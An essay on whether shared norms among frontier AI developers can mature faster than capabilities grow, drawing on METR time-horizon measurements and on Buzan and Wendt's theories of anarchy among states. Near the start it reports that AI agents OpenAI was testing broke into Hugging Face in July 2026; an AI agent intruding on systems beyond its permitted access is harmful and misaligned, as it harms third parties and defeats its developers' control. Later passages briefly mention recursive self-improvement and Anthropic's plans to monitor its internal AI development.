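# Can norms for frontier AI development mature faster than capabilities grow?

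## What does the question ask, and what would count as an answer?

Frontier AI development is the building of general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies or public bodies can afford it. At the end of 2026, frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build rival models. Their systems write software, look for weaknesses in computer networks and carry out parts of scientific research. The question is whether frontier developers, and the states that host them, can come to share stable rules about building such systems before the systems outgrow the rules.

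States have reasons to care about what a handful of companies do. An AI system that can break into networks can harm people in countries that had no say in its development, and a country whose companies lead may gain a military and economic advantage over the rest. The first kind of harm has already occurred. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment (making systems pursue the aims their developers intend) grew by 77% from January to September, and that growth picked up after the incident. On the larger dangers, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes researchers who fear that AI systems could overpower humanity within a few years, and adds that other people contest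 many of their premises.

### Norms, laws and pledges

A norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor should behave, whether or not the law requires it. For example, developers may test a model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. This testing is a norm if developers expect it of one another and think a company that skips it has done wrong.

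A law on testing differs from a norm because a legislature passes it and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A technical standard describes how to run the test, including which tasks to set, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and what score should count as a warning. A pledge is one developer's promise to test. It binds nobody else, and the developer can withdraw it. An institution is a lasting body or arrangement, such as a government institute that runs the tests and keeps the records.

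In practice, formal rules and norms can exist without each other. A country can pass a testing law that every developer treats as a nuisance and meets with the least possible effort, and developers can test routinely when no law requires it. Ten pledges in nearly the same words may not amount to a norm if each company would drop its pledge the week after a rival did.

In *Governing AI With Intelligence* (2024), Urs Gasser uses "norm" more widely, to cover ethics principles, technical standards and legislation, which together form a "thickening web of AI norms". He sorts these norms by what they do. Some, such as a duty to test, constrain developers. Others enable developers, such as rules creating legal zones where a company can try out a product without meeting every regulation. A third group levels the field between companies and the public, for example by making companies disclose test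 results. The sorting is useful, but his usage counts any written rule as a norm, even if nobody feels bound by it, and the question here depends on whether anyone does.

### Actors without a common authority

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. No world government can order the United States or China to have its AI models tested, or punish either for refusing, so states must agree on any rules and uphold them themselves. The political scientist Barry Buzan used the term "mature anarchy" for a system of states that does this well enough to keep insecurity low.

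Theories about states can help explain AI companies because competing developers are in a similar position. OpenAI cannot order Anthropic to test a model for another month. Each company decides how much care to take while watching what the others do, and none can be certain that its rivals keep their public promises in private.

The likeness has an important limit, because companies, unlike states, have governments above them. The EU's AI Act, as Gasser notes, sets requirements that developers must meet before they put certain products on the European market, and a federal statute could bind every developer in the United States. But a statute applies only within the country or market it governs, so a developer in California and one in Hangzhou may answer to no common authority. Where legislators have not yet acted, companies in the same country are also left to settle matters among themselves.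 Independent auditing of AI was in roughly that position in November 2026. Mother Jones describes requirements slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and argument in Congress, while outside evaluators still depended on company policy for access.

Companies also differ from states in ways that don't come from statutes. They can merge or go bankrupt, and they answer to investors. A finding about states therefore needs a separate check before anyone applies it to developers.

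### How fast capabilities grow

The time horizon is the most quoted measure of AI capability. It is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing their models.

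METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

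Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the system succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system matches an experienced employee. It also doesn't mean that the system works unattended for two hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

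The doubling time is the time in which the horizon doubles. The 2025 paper put it at about seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up from 2024. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series in round figures:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the original ChatGPT | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
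| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's confidence interval for the last of these runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, and a suite can measure a model accurately only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. Good long tasks are scarce. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the enlarged suite of *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

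METR has since extended the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the main figures, taken from The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and have no error bars, so they are best treated as rough. The models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models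 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, doubts that the original benchmark shows anything of substance. A computer scores the answers, no other agents interfere, mistakes are rarely penalized, and the human times come from a small and, in his view, biased sample. Figures from real work give his complaint some support, because a system with a true horizon of a week should do far better on tasks of a few hours than OpenAI's agents did. In October 2026, those agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%.

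At 80% reliability the gap is wider still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that agents can complete real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, sixteen minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. That comparison also calls for some caution, because OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. Still, the benchmark figures are poor evidence of how much work an AI system can take over, though they are better evidence that capability is rising fast.

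The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a broader measure. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so models can be compared even after the newer ones have mastered the older tests. A point on the index has no natural unit, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had tested, about five points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that Epoch estimates growth at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule Naam cites, either rate means that the 80% time horizon doubles about every four months. However, because the index is built from benchmarks, it shares their bias towards tidy tasks with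 checkable answers.

Public data also lag behind the models developers have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies hold unreleased models stronger than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration shows up only when the data include those models. METR, which saw such data during eleven weeks at Anthropic, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports its estimate that using AI in research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

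The cause of the change is disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### How norms and capabilities affect each other

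Norms and capabilities affect each other's speed, which complicates the question. New capabilities create a demand for rules. One example is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez explains that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. OpenAI wants governments to require developers to track and publish indicators of RSI.

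Growing capabilities can also make an existing norm less effective. If a model's capabilities exceed what the tests can measure, its developer can follow a norm of testing before release and still learn little about the model. Shared knowledge also goes out of date as capabilities grow. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for policymakers with the backing of 30 countries, began as an annual publication. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains that the report had to be updated before the year was out.

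Norms can also slow capability growth, though some would slow it only a little. Running one time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so a norm that required such a test before release would delay the release by about that long. The developer could still use the model internally during that time to build the next one. A norm that forbade further training until certain safeguards existed would slow capabilities much more. Some developers now discuss the pace of development openly. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes a second essay on pacing the frontier by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which says what AI legislation should include. He also describes a proposal from OpenAI to track progress by how well its base models predict text.

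### Three possible answers

The time horizon measures growth in capabilities, but no similar measure tracks how much stronger a norm, such as a rule against releasing untested models, has become. The comparison therefore has to rely on dated events: when actors agreed on a rule, whether they followed it when doing so put them at a disadvantage, and what AI systems could do by then.

The answer is yes if, at the present speed of development, shared rules about a given danger settle and hold before any developer has a system that poses it. The answer is no if the rules keep arriving after the systems they were meant to govern, even when developers and states make a serious effort. A third answer is that norms can mature in time only if development is slower than it is now. The difficulty with this answer is that a slowdown among rivals needs either an authority that can impose it or a shared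 expectation that everyone will keep to it. Such an expectation is itself a norm, and it would have to form while capabilities were still growing at full speed.

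## What makes an order without a common government mature?

Rivals who want a slowdown or any other common rule have to establish it with no authority above them. Theorists of international relations disagree about how far states can do that. Buzan (1984), in *Peace, Power, and Security*, took a middle position. He expected anarchy to outlast any period a government could usefully plan for, but thought states could make it much safer than it was in the early 1980s.

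### Buzan's range of anarchies

If every state claims the final say over its own territory, no authority is above them all. Sovereignty and anarchy therefore describe the same arrangement, which Buzan calls a decentralised form of political order.

Anarchies can differ in how many states they contain, how alike those states are, and how much the states respect one another. Buzan imagines a spectrum. At the primitive end, states are internally unstable and do not recognize one another politically. Each state holds as much territory as its power allows, force is the only rule, and wars are frequent. At the highly developed end, states treat one another as political equals. They draw their borders by a common principle, such as nationality or geography, and stay out of one another's domestic affairs even when their ideologies differ profoundly. International institutions may help them with global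 problems. Buzan calls the two ends immature and mature anarchy in *People, States and Fear* (1983, revised 1991), the book whose argument the article extends.

The maturity of an order without a common government depends in large part on whether its states recognise one another. If one state accepts its neighbour's right to exist and govern itself, the two may still quarrel over fishing grounds or tariffs, but the neighbour need not treat every quarrel as the start of a conquest. Without that recognition, the neighbour is safe only while the first state is too weak to conquer it, so it must treat any growth in that state's strength as a danger.

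Buzan also argues that a stable anarchy needs stable members, and that it "cannot exist until most of the units within it have themselves achieved political maturity". Unstable states, which for Buzan included much of the Third World of his time, are prone to local conflict, and more powerful states compete to intervene in them. He calls a state strong if it is cohesive, whatever its military power, so a large military power can be a weak state if its people don't accept its government. Stability also matters because a government that may fall next month can't promise much on behalf of its successor. The article doesn't spell out this last reason, but it follows from Buzan's argument.

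In what Buzan calls the security view, states can manage insecurity but never abolish it. States in a mature anarchy therefore keep their weapons, which can even support order if every government can see that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Peace researchers of the period hoped instead to remove the causes of war, and because anarchy makes war possible, many wanted to replace it or cancel its effects through disarmament. But states that gave up their weapons would still have the knowledge to rebuild them. Buzan also points out that these researchers took their bleak picture of anarchy from the realists they opposed, who advised each state to look after its own power. He asks governments to work as hard at reducing the threat that others see in them as at reducing their own vulnerability.

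Buzan neither expects nor wants a world government, which would end anarchy altogether. Humanity has no ideology for organising the planet that everyone could accept, and he values the independence and variety that separate states protect. He thinks the United Nations supports state sovereignty rather than being an early form of world government.

Buzan has good evidence that anarchy is durable. The state system had lasted for more than three centuries, and its membership had tripled in the three decades before he wrote. His evidence that states can reach the mature end of the spectrum is weaker. He imagines both ends, places the world of 1984 somewhere in the middle, and leaves the policies that would move it toward maturity to case studies. He also gives no way to tell whether states believe in an order or only tolerate it.

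### Enemies, rivals and friends

The political scientist Alexander Wendt supplies that missing distinction. As a constructivist, he explains what states want partly by their ideas about themselves and one another. Kenneth Waltz had explained international politics by anarchy and the distribution of military and economic capabilities. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, objects that we can't tell from those two facts whether any two states are friends or foes. British missiles had a different significance for the United States than Soviet missiles did, and American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba. Wendt concludes that if states fend for themselves and compete for power, they do so because of how they have treated one another and what they have learned to expect.

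In *Three cultures of anarchy*, a chapter of *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt (1999) sorts anarchies into three cultures by the role that dominates each. States see one another as enemies in a Hobbesian culture, as rivals in a Lockean culture and as friends in a Kantian culture.

Wendt defines these roles by recognition and by limits on violence. An enemy does not recognise the other side's right to exist as a free actor and so will not willingly limit its own violence. A rival accepts that right but wants to change the other's behaviour or take some of its property. Friends settle their disputes without violence and act as a team against outside threats. These definitions are narrower than everyday usage. Britain and Argentina fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but Wendt would not call them enemies, because neither was trying to destroy the other.

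Enmity between states tends to confirm itself. A state that believes it faces an enemy plans for the worst case, ignores conciliatory moves, arms as fast as it can and prepares to strike first. The other state sees those preparations and concludes that it faces an enemy too. Even if the original belief was false, both states are now dangerous to each other. Wendt adds that when enough states view one another in this way, the system passes a tipping point, after which states assume that any other state, even a newcomer, is an enemy.

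Wendt separately distinguishes three degrees to which states internalise the culture they live in. States may follow a norm because someone forces them to, because it serves their interests, or because they think it legitimate. Only at the third degree has the norm changed what they want. The following table gives an example of each of the nine combinations of the three cultures and three degrees.

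| Why states keep to the culture | Enemies | Rivals | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | They fight without limits because restrained states get conquered | They respect borders because a stronger power would punish them | They keep the peace because a dominant ally insists |
| Self-interest | They fight because conquest pays | They respect borders because secure borders help trade | They cooperate against a common opponent |
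| Legitimacy | They fight because they deny the other's right to exist | They respect borders because they think sovereignty right | They count the other's security as part of their own |

How friendly an order is therefore doesn't determine how deep it is. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany as allies from 1941 to 1945, but their partnership was shallow and collapsed within a few years of Germany's defeat. A hostile order can be deep. If two countries teach their children that the other has no right to exist, and their leaders owe their positions to that belief, the hostility may continue after both sides could safely end it.

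States can share norms without cooperating, since a norm they share may glorify war. Conflict can therefore persist among states that share norms, and states can also sign agreements that none of them believes in. Many scholars nonetheless assume that shared ideas grow as cooperation grows. Wendt finds this assumption even in Hedley Bull, whose book *The Anarchical Society* had argued that states can form a society without a government. Wendt concludes that states can leave a hostile order fairly easily if nobody believes in it deeply, while a friendly order that states do believe in deeply is hard to create and hard to undo.

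This complicates Buzan's spectrum. States could recognise one another, respect each other's borders and staff a full set of international institutions only because one great power would punish them otherwise. They would look mature until that power declined. Buzan also regards regression as a constant danger in any anarchy, whereas Wendt thinks that international politics may not progress towards friendship but is unlikely to slide back. In later work, Wendt argued that it will end in a world state.

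### France and Germany in 1938 and 1988

In December 1938 the French and German foreign ministers, Georges Bonnet and Joachim von Ribbentrop, signed a declaration in Paris. The two governments recognised their common border as final and promised to consult each other if a dispute threatened the peace. Germany had annexed Austria that spring and had taken the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in the autumn, with French consent. Seventeen months after the declaration, German troops invaded France.

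In January 1988 France and West Germany set up a joint council for defence and security, 25 years after the Élysée Treaty had committed them to regular consultation. France had nuclear weapons and West Germany did not, so France could do its neighbour far more damage than in 1938. Yet West Germans did not worry that France would attack them, only that French short-range missiles might land on German soil in a war with the Soviet bloc.

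No government stood above France and Germany in either 1938 or 1988, yet their relationship moved most of the way from one end of Buzan's spectrum to the other between those years. The recognition Germany gave France on paper in 1938 contradicted what Hitler had written, which was that France was the mortal enemy of the German people. By 1988 recognition was so ordinary that hardly anyone remarked on it, and the two countries had gone from enemies to friends, in Wendt's terms.

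The norm against war between France and Germany seems to have deepened by stages. After 1945, defeat and occupation left Germany no choice. From the 1950s onwards, a common market in coal and steel and a shared fear of the Soviet Union gave both countries reasons to cooperate. At some point, most French and German people came to find a war between them unthinkable. That last stage is hard to date, because in 1988 a government acting from interest would have behaved the same way as one acting from conviction. Neither country went back to preparing for war with the other after the Soviet threat disappeared and reunification made Germany larger. This is only partial evidence of conviction, because the economic interest remained.

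The case also supports Buzan's fear of regression. Germany had accepted its western border once before, in the Locarno treaties of 1925, but it broke them in 1936 by sending troops into the demilitarised Rhineland. Wendt could reply that Germans had never held the Locarno settlement deeply. His confidence that orders seldom regress would then apply only to deeply held orders, and few young norms are held that deeply.

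The example goes against Buzan's wording on internal strength. Germany in 1938 was stable and tightly controlled, and that made it more dangerous, because it had no institution that could hold its leader to his word. West Germany in 1988 had courts, a parliament and a constitution that outlawed preparations for a war of aggression. The quality that matters is a member's ability to bind itself, and cohesion is only part of that.

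The comparison is imperfect because anarchy was not quite constant between the two dates. By 1988 both countries accepted rulings of the European Court of Justice, American troops were stationed in West Germany, and the wartime Allies still held some legal rights over it. A sceptic could credit the peace to these partial authorities.

### Donnelly's objection

Jack Donnelly, a political scientist at the University of Denver, doubts that anarchy explains much. In *The discourse of anarchy in IR* (2015), he examined 145 books on international relations published between 1895 and 1978 and found that anarchy was rarely a central analytical concept in them. It became one only in the 1980s. He adds that scholars still have no agreed definition of anarchy and that the effects they attribute to it are not effects of anarchy alone. He would return the concept to the background of the field.

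The history by itself is a weak objection, since a recent concept can be useful. The causal argument is stronger, and Donnelly (2012) had already given a striking example for it in *The Elements of the Structures of International Systems*. Simple hunter-gatherer bands fit Waltz's model of an anarchic order perfectly, yet they have no warfare and don't measure their gains against those of other bands. They also have no security dilemma, the situation in which steps that one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. If anarchy were enough to produce such behaviour, these bands would show it too. A critic might answer that a small band owns little worth seizing and has no standing army. That is a fair reason not to expect states to live like hunter-gatherers, but it makes wealth and armies part of the cause, which supports Donnelly's main point that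 anarchy alone is not enough.

Most of the maturity idea still holds. Buzan himself writes that anarchy does not strictly cause war and only provides the divided political conditions in which wars are common. Wendt calls anarchy an empty vessel with no logic of its own. The range from crude to stable orders describes how actors without a common government can treat one another, whatever causes their behaviour.

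Buzan's explanation of why anarchy persists is harder to defend. He argues that the system forces each state to struggle for its own survival, and that the states' success in this struggle keeps the system going. This assumes the effect that Donnelly disputes. Buzan also requires states in a mature anarchy to treat one another as equals, but this can at most mean equal legal standing, since great powers plainly outrank small ones. Wendt admits that such disparities cast doubt on the assumption of anarchy, but he sets the problem aside.

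Donnelly's objection implies that if AI developers race one another, the lack of a common authority can't be the full explanation. Their need for money, the technology and their beliefs about one another may matter as much, and a norm that changes none of these may do little.

### What carries over to AI developers

Buzan writes that people who feel insecure pool their resources in organisations, including banks, insurance companies and cooperatives as well as states. These organisations become actors in their own right, and competition between them makes the insecurity worse. States differ from the rest because they command their members so completely and have primacy in the control of force.

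The self-confirming suspicion that Wendt describes can arise among frontier developers even though they have no armies, because it requires only beliefs about others. A developer that expects its rivals to cut corners on safety has a reason to do the same. When its rivals notice, their suspicions look justified. The reverse can also happen if developers see one another take precautions that put them at a disadvantage, and come to expect this of each other.

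The right to exist doesn't carry over well from states to companies. A state that sets out to destroy another breaks the most basic rule of a mature anarchy, but a company breaks no rule by driving a competitor out of business with a better product. Friendship doesn't carry over well either, because the law treats some kinds of cooperation between competitors as a cartel. Mutual recognition among developers can therefore mean only that each accepts the others as legitimate parties to common rules and believes they can keep a promise. A developer convinced that it alone can build powerful AI responsibly withholds this recognition, even if it wishes its rivals no harm, and will see little point in any rule that might let them catch up.

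Frontier developers are also few, which makes it easier to notice when one of them breaks a rule. But the group changes faster than the set of states does. A well-funded newcomer can reach the frontier within a few years without having agreed to anything, and the others must then persuade it to accept rules it had no part in making.

The ties between these companies have no equivalent among states. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Google, which owns DeepMind, has invested in Anthropic. People who change jobs bring their habits and their sense of what is acceptable with them, so norms can spread through hiring. An investor with stakes in two developers may also prefer that they avoid a ruinous race. But employees also bring technical knowledge, which helps rivals catch up, and investors can press every company they invest in for faster returns. Theories of anarchy give no guidance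 on which of these effects is stronger.

A company's promises are less durable than a state's. States seldom disappear, so there is usually a government that others can hold responsible for an old commitment. A developer can go bankrupt, or a buyer can take it over and drop its policies. Control of a company can also shift without a sale. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone. The board had formal authority over the company but could not make its decision hold. Buzan's concern about internally unstable members applies here.

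Developers also answer to governments. This can help them bind themselves, since courts can enforce promises that a company puts into a contract. Governments can also force every developer in their territory to follow a rule. Developers would then comply at first because they are forced to, which is the shallowest of Wendt's three degrees of internalisation, and perhaps later reach a deeper one. However, a government may want a developer to break a norm, for example by supplying a capability that the developer's competitors have agreed to withhold. Because national rules stop at the border, norms between developers in different countries depend partly on norms between their governments.

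### The maturity test

The maturity test combines ideas from Buzan and Wendt, neither of whom drew up a checklist for judging a set of norms. It is designed for both states and AI developers and consists of five questions.

1. Do the members recognise one another as legitimate parties to the rules? Buzan treats recognition as the main feature of a developed anarchy, and Wendt uses it to separate rivals from enemies.

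2. Do the members agree on what the norm requires? Buzan's mature states draw their borders by a common principle, so each can tell when another has crossed one. Because Wendt shows that actors can also share harmful norms, an assessor has to ask what exactly they have agreed to, as well as whether they agree.

3. Do the members comply when compliance is costly? Force, self-interest and conviction all produce the same conduct while a norm is cheap to keep. They come apart when the punishment weakens or a breach would bring a large advantage.

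4. Does the norm last? A mature norm should survive a change of leaders, a crisis and a shift in the balance of power between the members, since Buzan's anarchies can regress and Wendt's shallow ones depend on circumstances.

5. Can the members bind themselves? This replaces Buzan's demand for internal stability, which Germany met in 1938. What counts is whether something inside a state or company, such as a court or an independent board, can hold its leaders to a promise they would like to drop.

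Applied to France and Germany, the test gives the following results.

| Question | 1938 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | On paper only | Yes |
| Agreed content | Yes for the shared border; the two ministers later disputed what France had conceded in eastern Europe | Yes |
| Compliance when costly | No: Germany invaded in 1940 | Little tested, because neither side had much to gain from a breach |
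| Durability | No | Probably: the arrangements had survived several changes of government |
| Members able to bind themselves | France yes, Germany no | Yes |

A set of norms that fails on costly compliance or self-binding is fragile, however well it does on the other questions, so the answers can't be added up into a single score. The declaration of 1938 was clear about the border, but that clarity did not stop Germany from attacking.

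New norms are at a disadvantage because it takes time to show that a norm lasts, and developers can't show that they will follow it against their own interests until they have a strong reason to break it. A rule that developers adopted last month hasn't failed either test, but nobody can yet know whether it would pass. An assessor can wait to find out in a slow-moving field, but the AI systems that a rule covers may change a great deal before anyone has a strong reason to break it.

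## Does a growing technological threat push rivals towards order?

Rivals without a common government may need decades to show that their rules hold. A growing danger could shorten that time by frightening them into cooperation, or lengthen it by frightening them into competing harder. Scholars of international relations have argued for both possibilities since the 1950s, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind.

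### When states can no longer protect their people

John Herz, the political scientist who named the security dilemma, gave an early version of the hopeful view in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). He assumed that people owe their loyalty to whatever political unit can protect them. In the Middle Ages, a walled town or a lord with a castle often provided that protection. Gunpowder made the walls useless, and larger states took over, with fortified frontiers and standing armies that formed a hard shell around the population. Bombers and nuclear missiles can fly over this shell and destroy a state's cities without first defeating its army, so Herz expected the territorial state to become obsolete, as the castle had.

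He took back much of this forecast in 1968. By then dozens of former colonies had become states and were guarding their independence, and nuclear weapons had proved too destructive to be much use for conquest.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made Herz's idea more systematic. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) summarises essays Deudney wrote between 1995 and 2000. The argument is roughly as follows.

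1. People without a government have good reason to accept a common power, because even a weak person can kill a strong one. This premise comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes.
2. Hobbes did not extend it to states, which could rarely kill one another at a stroke.
3. Technology raises the damage that political units can do to one another and the distance over which they can do it.
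4. As that capacity grows, only larger units can keep their members safe.
5. Nuclear missiles have made states as easy to kill as individuals, so security now requires some common power on the scale of the planet.

Deudney's image for the change is that states used to resemble billiard balls and now resemble eggs.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney applies the argument to a much longer history, from the Greek city-states to the nuclear age. He argues that as destructive capacity grows, anarchy that people could once live with becomes unlivable, and over a wider area. He also warns against replacing anarchy with a ruler whom nobody can restrain, since such a ruler threatens people's safety as much as anarchy does. He wants political units to bind one another without any of them ruling the rest. His main example is the American union before the Civil War, whose member states kept their own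 militias under a federal government with limited powers.

Deudney claims only that integration is probable. He treats new weapons as coming from outside politics, and thinks a common power could become necessary without anyone creating it.

### Wendt's five stages

Wendt accepts much of this but gives two reasons why danger can't produce a world state by itself. One, from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, is that a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect to be destroyed in retaliation, so even very vulnerable states can deter one another. They may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

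The other reason is that cooperation is hard to start. Hobbes was telling people who already had a government to obey it, because its collapse would be worse. People without a government would all gain by submitting to a common power, but whoever submits first has no protection if the others change their minds. A police force doesn't solve this, because its armed members could turn on one another with nobody above them to prevent it.

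Wendt therefore adds another motive, the desire for recognition, by which he means legal standing as an independent subject whose rights others must respect. A slave lacks it entirely. People risk their lives for recognition in wars and revolutions, so Wendt ranks this desire alongside the desire for safety. He thinks orders that deny recognition to some of their members are unstable in the long run, because suppressing people takes a lot of resources and because, as the philosopher Hegel argued, a master gets little satisfaction from the recognition of someone he considers worthless.

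Because of the security dilemma, states compete over the quality of their weapons as well as the number, and they copy each other's successful advances. As the technology improves, war becomes more destructive, and an order in which groups have to fight for recognition becomes harder to sustain. Wendt expects this pressure to move the world through five stages, of which the first, second and fourth match his cultures of enemies, rivals and friends.

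| Stage | What members recognise | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; any state may conquer another | The strong absorb the weak, or equals exhaust each other |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty, though limited war remains legitimate | Citizens die in wars that their state did not need to fight to survive |
| World society | One another's citizens too, so they give up war | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
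| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Each state keeps the right to leave and rearm |
| World state | Equal standing for all, which a common power enforces | It does last, apart from temporary breakdowns |

Wendt defines the eventual world state by a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It need not resemble a national government, since countries could keep their own armies, cultures and local politics. He thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole planet, would qualify.

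In his January 2003 draft, Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. The version he published later that year changed this to 100 to 200 years, with a question mark. He says his argument doesn't depend on the date, but the date matters to anyone who hopes this process will govern a fast-moving technology.

Few scholars accept Wendt's conclusion that a world state is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes him as something of an outlier in a debate where hardly anyone wants a centralised, coercive world government. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little except death is beyond human choice. Wendt had anticipated this objection, arguing that people still choose how and how quickly they reach a world state, and that his theory fixes only the outcome.

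That reply makes the theory hard to test. A world war or the collapse of every international institution would count as a temporary step back, and because the theory sets no deadline, no delay counts against it. As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has fewer than 200 today. But conquest accounts for much of that decline, so the decline is better evidence that political units grow than that they come to recognise one another as equals.

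The last step, which Wendt calls the most difficult, also has a weakness. Great powers already get most of the benefits of recognition and would give up the most by joining a world state. To explain why they would join, Wendt points to the spread of destructive weapons among small states and groups, citing North Korea and al-Qaeda. His argument then relies on fear to win over the states whose consent matters most, and deterrence and distrust can block that effect here as they did earlier in the argument. In Science 2.0's interview *Wendt and World State*, he still says that recognition is the main driver and that technology plays a subsidiary role.

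### Buzan on knowledge and arms races

Wendt thinks rivalry makes weapons more destructive. Buzan had argued in 1984 that weapons would become more destructive even without rivalry, because science would advance anyway. The knowledge behind the industrial revolution also mechanised war, and once theoretical physics had advanced far enough, governments could not ignore that nuclear weapons were feasible. Rivalry speeds this up and steers research towards military uses, but civilian research would keep expanding the range of weapons states could build even if they stopped quarrelling.

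Knowledge also limits what disarmament can achieve. The Soviet Union rejected American proposals for international control of atomic energy after 1945 partly because the Americans had already tested a bomb and would have kept the know-how. Buzan expects governments in a disarmed world to worry about which of them could rearm first, and about civilian goods, since an attacker could turn airliners and industrial poisons into weapons. He thinks a government could stop the growth of knowledge only by measures too harsh for any society to accept.

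If Buzan is right, better relations between states would not stop the danger from growing. Even states in a mature anarchy would face one new weapon after another, and they would have to keep extending their rules to cover weapons that did not exist when they agreed on the rules.

He also doubted that danger would end anarchy. People had expected the world economy, universal organisations and ever more terrible weapons to end the system of separate states, but by 1984 none had significantly affected it. He saw no sign that global communications or shared environmental problems would have more effect.

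This record is good evidence against Herz's original forecast. It is weaker evidence against Deudney's narrower claim that anarchy has become unsafe, because people can survive a serious risk for a long time by luck. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year, the probability of avoiding one for the 39 years from 1945 to 1984 would be 0.99 to the power of 39, or about 68%. Over 200 years it would fall to about 13%. Someone writing in 1984 could not have told from the survival of the state system alone whether the annual risk was 1% or much smaller.

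Buzan sees some benefit in growing destructiveness. Nuclear weapons gave states so much excess destructive power that, for the first time, deterrence might reliably prevent a major war. Buzan thought that if states could make deterrence stable, it would be a long step towards a more mature anarchy. A threat could then improve an order without replacing it, a possibility neither Herz nor Wendt had in mind.

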